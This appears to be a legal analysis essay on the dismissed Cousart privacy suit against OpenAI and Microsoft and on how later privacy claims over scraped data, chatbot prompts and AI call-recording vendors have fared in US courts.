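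The legal press mostly reported the decision in these terms. Konnath (2024), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Beat Overstuffed Privacy Suit, For Now*, included "for now" in the headline, as Reuters had. Law360 also used the phrase to describe the dismissal of a similar suit against Google, in *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed*. *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (Mealey's, 2024) concentrated on the judge's scolding.

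Gatto reacted to the warning about the class with "Ouch!" He thought there were legitimate open questions about AI training and that plaintiffs would need cogent claims, rather than "voluminous ramblings", to get them answered.

The professional biography of Kathryn Cahoy, a class action defence lawyer at Wen's firm, lists the defeat of a "landmark class action lawsuit" against Microsoft and OpenAI over scraping and users' prompts. It says the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, named the win one of its Top Verdicts of 2024. The biography does not name the case, but the description fits Cousart. Cousart, however, ended without a verdict, and the judge had said that he could hardly assess the claims.

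### No amended complaint

On the day of the ruling, the plaintiffs seemed certain to continue. Ryan Clarkson said in a statement to Reuters that "our clients are on the right side of this" and promised to amend the complaint "with the requested precision and brevity".

In June 2024 the plaintiffs decided not to amend their complaint. Mealey's *Plaintiffs Won’t Amend Privacy Action Involving ChatGPT After Dismissal* reported the decision without a reason, and no public explanation from Clarkson or Morgan & Morgan has turned up. News coverage also leaves out Chhabria's deadline for amending and how the case formally closed, so it is unclear whether these plaintiffs could sue again.

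If the plaintiffs had told Chhabria that they would not amend and he had entered judgment against them, they could have appealed, relying mainly on Hearns. But such a judgment usually prevents plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again, unless the judge specifies otherwise.

If they instead filed a notice of voluntary dismissal, they would normally have been free to sue again. But under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 41, when someone who has already dismissed a suit voluntarily files a second notice dismissing the same claim, the second dismissal counts as a decision against them on the merits. The plaintiffs in P.M. had voluntarily dismissed that suit in September 2023. If any of them joined Cousart when Clarkson did, a second notice would have ended their claims for good, while A.T. and J.H. could still have refiled.

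How the case ended makes little difference to people other than the named plaintiffs. Chhabria never certified a class, so the case did not bind the millions of people the plaintiffs had hoped to represent. The obstacle for those people would be the deadline to sue, which is generally one year under CIPA and two under the ECPA. A proposed class action pauses the deadline for the individual claims of the people it covers, but the Supreme Court held in China Agritech v. Resh (2018) that it does not do so for a new class action.

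## How similar privacy claims have fared in other AI cases

Chhabria never decided whether the Cousart claims were valid, so rulings in similar cases are the best guide to how they might have fared. The results have depended mostly on how the company got the data. Privacy claims over scraped public pages have not succeeded, and judges have rarely ruled on training with chatbot conversations. The most successful plaintiffs have been people who phoned a business and allege that an AI company secretly listened to the call.

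Nearly all of these rulings come from federal trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them. A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss still has to prove their claims.

### Scraped public data

Clarkson sued Google on 11 July 2023, about two weeks after it first sued OpenAI. The complaint accused Google of secretly taking everything that hundreds of millions of Americans had ever made and put online, and using it to build the chatbot Bard, according to Law360's *J. L. et al v. Alphabet Inc. et al*. Google called the complaint an "anti-AI polemic". After the plaintiffs amended it, Google told the court they had "only made things worse".

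Judge Martínez-Olguín of the Northern District of California dismissed the amended complaint against Google on 6 June 2024, thirteen days after Chhabria dismissed Cousart, and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file a new one. *Judge grants Google's motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes the passage in which she cited "the concerns expressed by Judge Chhabria" and the two suits' overlapping plaintiffs, lawyers and claims. She does not mention length in the quoted passage, but Chhabria's concerns were mostly about length and irrelevance, so she presumably saw the same faults in the Google complaint.

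This time they did, but the case soon became a copyright case. By September 2024 the two sides were arguing over whether Google had illegally used an author's copyrighted work, according to Law360's *Google, Author Wrap Briefing On Dismissal Of Trimmed AI Copyright Suit* (2024). Ryan Clarkson then signed a joint *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024) with lawyers for a group of visual artists. Both counts are for copyright infringement. The complaint no longer included the privacy claims, and no judge had ruled on their merits.

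The new complaint is much more specific than the September 2023 complaint in Cousart. It lists the addresses of three pirate websites where the lawyers found Candyfreak, a book by Steve Almond, one of the plaintiffs, and alleges that these sites fed two datasets Google used for training. Microsoft had objected that no one in Cousart provided this kind of detail.

Specific facts also decided which parts of the Google case survived. In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee let the infringement claims proceed against six Google models, including Gemini, but dismissed them for ten others because the plaintiffs "do not allege any facts regarding these models at all", according to Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* (2025). By October, the plaintiffs had a court order for Google's training datasets and were asking for more. At a hearing in February 2026, Lee considered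 whether she could group thousands of authors and artists into classes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026).

Clarkson got much further with copyright claims than with privacy claims, but the proposed class now includes only owners of registered copyrights. That leaves out nearly all of the hundreds of millions of internet users in the original proposed class.

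Denial v. OpenAI may eventually show whether people without a registered copyright can sue on other grounds. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm filed it in the Northern District of California on 30 June 2025 for three writers of articles and other short texts, who allege that OpenAI and Microsoft took their work from pirate libraries or scraped it from the web. American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement, so the lawyers pleaded other claims for a separate class of unregistered works. These include claims under the CFAA and for conversion and larceny, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Denial v. OpenAI complaint* (2025). All three were also counts in Cousart. No ruling on them in Denial has turned up.

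Rulings on related claims are not encouraging for the Denial plaintiffs. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria allows Kadrey plaintiffs to proceed against Meta with DMCA CMI* (2025) reported in March 2025 that Chhabria himself had dismissed a claim under California's computer-access statute, the state's counterpart to the CFAA, in a suit by authors against Meta. The authors had alleged that Meta took their books, but not that it accessed their computers. The writers in Denial may have the same problem, since OpenAI could copy an article from a magazine's website without accessing any computer its author owned.

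In New York, Judge Sidney Stein held on 15 December 2025 that federal copyright law overrides the publisher Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment from AI training, according to Sookman (2025) in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*. In Millette v. OpenAI, Judge Edward Davila also dismissed state-law claims against OpenAI with prejudice in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2025). But the plaintiffs had not opposed the motion, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how a contested claim would fare.

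Copyright law would not necessarily override a privacy claim. In the earlier example of a woman who wrote about her divorce on a public forum, copyright covers her wording but not the fact that she got divorced. A claim that OpenAI stole her post looks a lot like a copyright claim, but a claim that it intruded on her private life does not. The intrusion claim still has the problem that she published the post.

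Scraping claims have a better chance when the scraper bypassed a technical barrier. On 24 September 2025, Judge Consuelo Marshall of the federal court in Los Angeles refused to dismiss a claim under California's computer-access statute by Famous Birthdays, a website of celebrity biographies. The site had alleged that an influencer-marketing company bypassed technical measures to scrape it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025). A request not to crawl a site may not count as a barrier. In the Ziff Davis case, Stein held that crawlers did not violate a federal ban on circumventing copyright protections when they ignored robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

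But Famous Birthdays was suing over its own website, and none of the celebrities were plaintiffs. Even if OpenAI had broken into a forum to copy the divorce post, the forum's owner would have a more obvious claim than the woman who wrote it.

### What users type into a chatbot

The Cousart plaintiffs also objected to OpenAI training on what people typed into ChatGPT. No ruling has turned up on whether that is legal without valid consent. The most direct test so far is Doe v. OpenAI, a proposed class action filed in the Northern District of California on 13 October 2026. The plaintiffs, a mother and her two children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), allege that OpenAI took "vast amounts of highly sensitive and valuable data" from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT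 Data To Train LLMs*).

Suing on behalf of children is a sensible way to avoid the defence of consent. An adult who accepted OpenAI's terms has probably agreed to some use of their data, but minors in California can cancel most contracts, and federal law requires a parent's permission before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. The plaintiffs may still have to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was dealing with children.

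Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the next day. They mainly accused it of falsely presenting its products as safe, but they also objected to how it collects and uses children's data. Montana's suit includes a claim under state privacy law. The attorneys general filed in their own states' courts, where the federal rules on standing and class actions do not apply, so they may get a ruling on children's data more easily than the family in Doe.

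Users of two other services have also sued over training. A LinkedIn customer alleged in January 2025 that the company had quietly opted users into a data-sharing program and shared Premium customers' messages with third parties, but he withdrew the case less than two weeks later. *Claims That LinkedIn Trained AI With Personal Data Are Scrapped* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the dismissal was voluntary and without prejudice, so the claims remain undecided. In Khan v. Figma, customers allege that the design-software company changed its terms and began training on their content by default. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) lists that suit among the new filings to watch.

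The closest decided case is Thele v. Google, which concerned an AI tool reading people's messages rather than training on them. The plaintiffs sued under CIPA and other privacy laws, alleging that Google had once asked users to opt in to its Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet but later turned them on by default. A judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the case for lack of standing on 7 July 2026. According to Wen, the plaintiffs had listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" seen but did not identify "what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used". Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reported that the judge gave them leave to amend.

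That is close to Microsoft's objection in Cousart. A ChatGPT user could answer part of it by producing a saved conversation and showing that the training setting was on, but could not see whether OpenAI trained on that conversation. At this early stage, a judge might find the claim plausible based on OpenAI's own statement that it trains on such chats.

Standing has also become harder for privacy plaintiffs to establish since Cousart. In Popa v. Microsoft (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a woman could not sue over software that recorded her clicks and mouse movements on a pet-supply website, because she had not identified anything embarrassing or private that it collected. Judges have continued to ask for facts showing the disclosure of "highly offensive" information, according to Lia (2026), in *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat*. A question to ChatGPT about a breast lump might well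 qualify, but a class of everyone who has used ChatGPT includes many people who only asked for recipes, which would not.

#### Suits over sharing chats

Several other suits from 2026 concern who else saw ChatGPT users' conversations, rather than the use of data for training. In Couture v. OpenAI, filed in the Southern District of California on 13 May, a San Diego woman alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google. The 36-page complaint contains four counts and proposes a class of all US residents who have accessed ChatGPT.com, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026).

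Couture's wiretap theory is stronger than most of those in Cousart because Meta and Google were third parties to her chats with OpenAI. But even if she wins, OpenAI could remove the tracking code and keep training on everybody's chats.

MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the judge in August to dismiss the case, arguing that its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. Couture had by then amended her complaint to quote OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally", according to the newsletter summary in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). The quotation is a good reply to the idea that users should not expect privacy, but a weaker one to the argument that they agreed to the policy. I found no ruling on the motion.

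A similar suit in the Northern District, Lim v. OpenAI, was voluntarily dismissed without prejudice on the day Couture sued, so it is also undecided. p4sc4l points out in *When a user communicated with ChatGPT* that such a case depends on proving that the tracking code passed on the content of prompts and not just generic analytics data. In September 2026, two other users alleged that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. That suit is still at the allegation stage.

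Judges have reached different results on whether users of online services agree to the terms. Lia wrote that companies can still win a motion to dismiss by pointing to their privacy policies. But in August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send a privacy suit against xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, to Texas, even though xAI's terms required the case to be heard there. The judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling was about where to hold the case, but users can also argue that they did not consent to data collection under terms they never had proper notice of. Morgan & Morgan had called OpenAI's disclosures inconspicuous in 2023, so the notice argument in Cousart was at least arguable.

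### Conversations recorded by an AI vendor

Many businesses now use another company's AI to answer or analyse their phone calls. A caller may think she is talking only to a restaurant while the AI vendor processes every word. Plaintiffs have brought wiretap claims over this, and some have survived.

In Taylor v. ConverseNow, a woman who phoned in a pizza order alleged that her call went through the servers of ConverseNow, which supplies AI voice assistants to restaurants including Domino's, and that the company captured her name, address and credit card details. On 11 August 2025, Judge Susan Illston of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss her CIPA claims (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025).

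The main dispute in these cases is whether the vendor is a third party or just a tool the restaurant uses, like a tape recorder. California judges have used two tests to decide this.

Under the "extension" test, a vendor counts as part of its customer's business unless it uses the recordings for its own purposes. In Graham v. Noom (2021), a judge in the Northern District of California applied this test to FullStory, which recorded what visitors did on a diet website. The judge dismissed the wiretap claims because the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data for itself.

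Illston chose the "capability" test, under which a vendor counts as an outsider if it could use the recordings for itself, whether or not it does. In Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023), the same court argued for this test on the grounds that CIPA bans secretly reading a communication and separately bans using what was learned. The ban on reading would be pointless if outsiders broke the law only when they used the information.

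This is a good reading of the statute, but it covers a lot of ordinary software. Almost any company that stores recordings on its own servers is technically able to use them for other purposes. CIPA allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so a vendor that has never looked at a customer's calls could still face a very large claim.

A vendor that trains its own models on the calls probably fails both tests, because it is using other people's conversations to improve a product it sells to all its customers. In Valencia v. Invoca, a case like this, Invoca's software allegedly recorded customer-service calls and ran them through an AI algorithm to produce transcripts and reports for its client. On 17 November 2025, the federal court for the Southern District of California let the CIPA claim proceed. According to Farley and Saladrigas, the judge acknowledged the split between the tests and applied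 the capability test, but also found that the plaintiff had alleged that Invoca actually used the calls for its own purposes.

The choice of test matters more when a vendor promises not to train on customer data. In Ambriz v. Google (2025), another Northern District judge applied the capability test to Google's call-centre AI, although Google's terms said it would not train on a customer's data without permission. OpenAI made a similar promise to its API customers in 2023. That promise could defeat a claim by someone who typed a question into a hospital's website that used the API if the court applied the extension test, but it might not help OpenAI much under the capability test.

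The alleged wrong in these cases is listening without permission. None of the judges held that training on recorded calls is illegal in itself, and training matters mainly because it helps show that the vendor was an outsider. If the restaurant had told callers about ConverseNow and they had stayed on the line, the wiretap claim would probably fail even if ConverseNow trained on every order.

In Lisota v. Heartland Dental, the plaintiff alleged that RingCentral's AI phone service secretly transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. On 13 January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois found that she had standing, because secret listening resembles a traditional invasion of privacy, but dismissed her claim without prejudice. She had sued only under the federal wiretap law, which exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of their business. Farley and Saladrigas explain that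 the judge considered real-time AI analysis essential to RingCentral's product, an "AI-powered business communications platform".

The judge did not need to decide whether RingCentral was a third party, so Lisota does not contradict the California rulings. The decision also does not rule out a claim about training. The judge distinguished cases in which a company used intercepted messages for targeted advertising, a separate business from carrying the call. RingCentral needs to process a patient's words to transcribe them, but it does not obviously need to keep them to train future models.

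Chhabria has since proved sceptical of CIPA claims too. In Doe v. Eating Recovery Center (October 2025), he ruled against a woman who objected that a clinic's website had shared data about her visit with Meta. He found no evidence that Meta had read the data in transit, as CIPA requires, and called the statute's language "a total mess". An AI that transcribes a call as the caller speaks fits the statute more easily. But the Cousart plaintiffs would have had to argue before Chhabria that OpenAI read website visitors' messages in transit, rather than after they arrived.

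### Comparing the three routes

| How the company got the data | Could plaintiffs identify their own data? | Had they consented? | Was it private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping public pages | Rarely in privacy suits; authors and artists have done it by tracing works to known datasets | Usually not | Usually not |
| Users typing into a chatbot | Yes, but not what the company then did with it | Often disputed; weaker for children | Sometimes very |
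| A vendor recording calls | Yes, a particular call | Not if nobody told them about the vendor | Varies, from pizza orders to medical calls |

Callers who sue over recorded calls have an advantage because the recording itself is the alleged violation. The pizza customer who sued ConverseNow knew when she called and what she said, and ConverseNow's job was to process that call. Someone who objects to AI training has to show what a company later did with their data, and the company does not publish its training data.

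Callers can also more easily argue that they didn't consent, because they may never have heard of the vendor, whereas a ChatGPT user knows that OpenAI is receiving the message. Farley and Saladrigas, who advise companies, warn that the usual announcement that "this call may be recorded" may not be enough if a third party is analysing the call live.

Privacy is the callers' weakest point, because a pizza order is less sensitive than much of what people tell ChatGPT. Illston ruled about two weeks before the Ninth Circuit decided Popa, which would now give ConverseNow's lawyers a stronger argument that the plaintiff lacked standing. Still, a credit card number is more private than the mouse movements on a pet-supply website at issue in Popa. The suits over AI note-taking in doctors' offices would not have difficulty showing that the information was private. Patients in two California state cases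 allege that AI tools recorded their appointments without permission and then produced notes falsely stating that they had agreed.

These rulings favour the narrow claim in Cousart about messages sent to OpenAI through other companies' websites. The scraping claims covered far more people, but no ruling since 2024 has made them look stronger.
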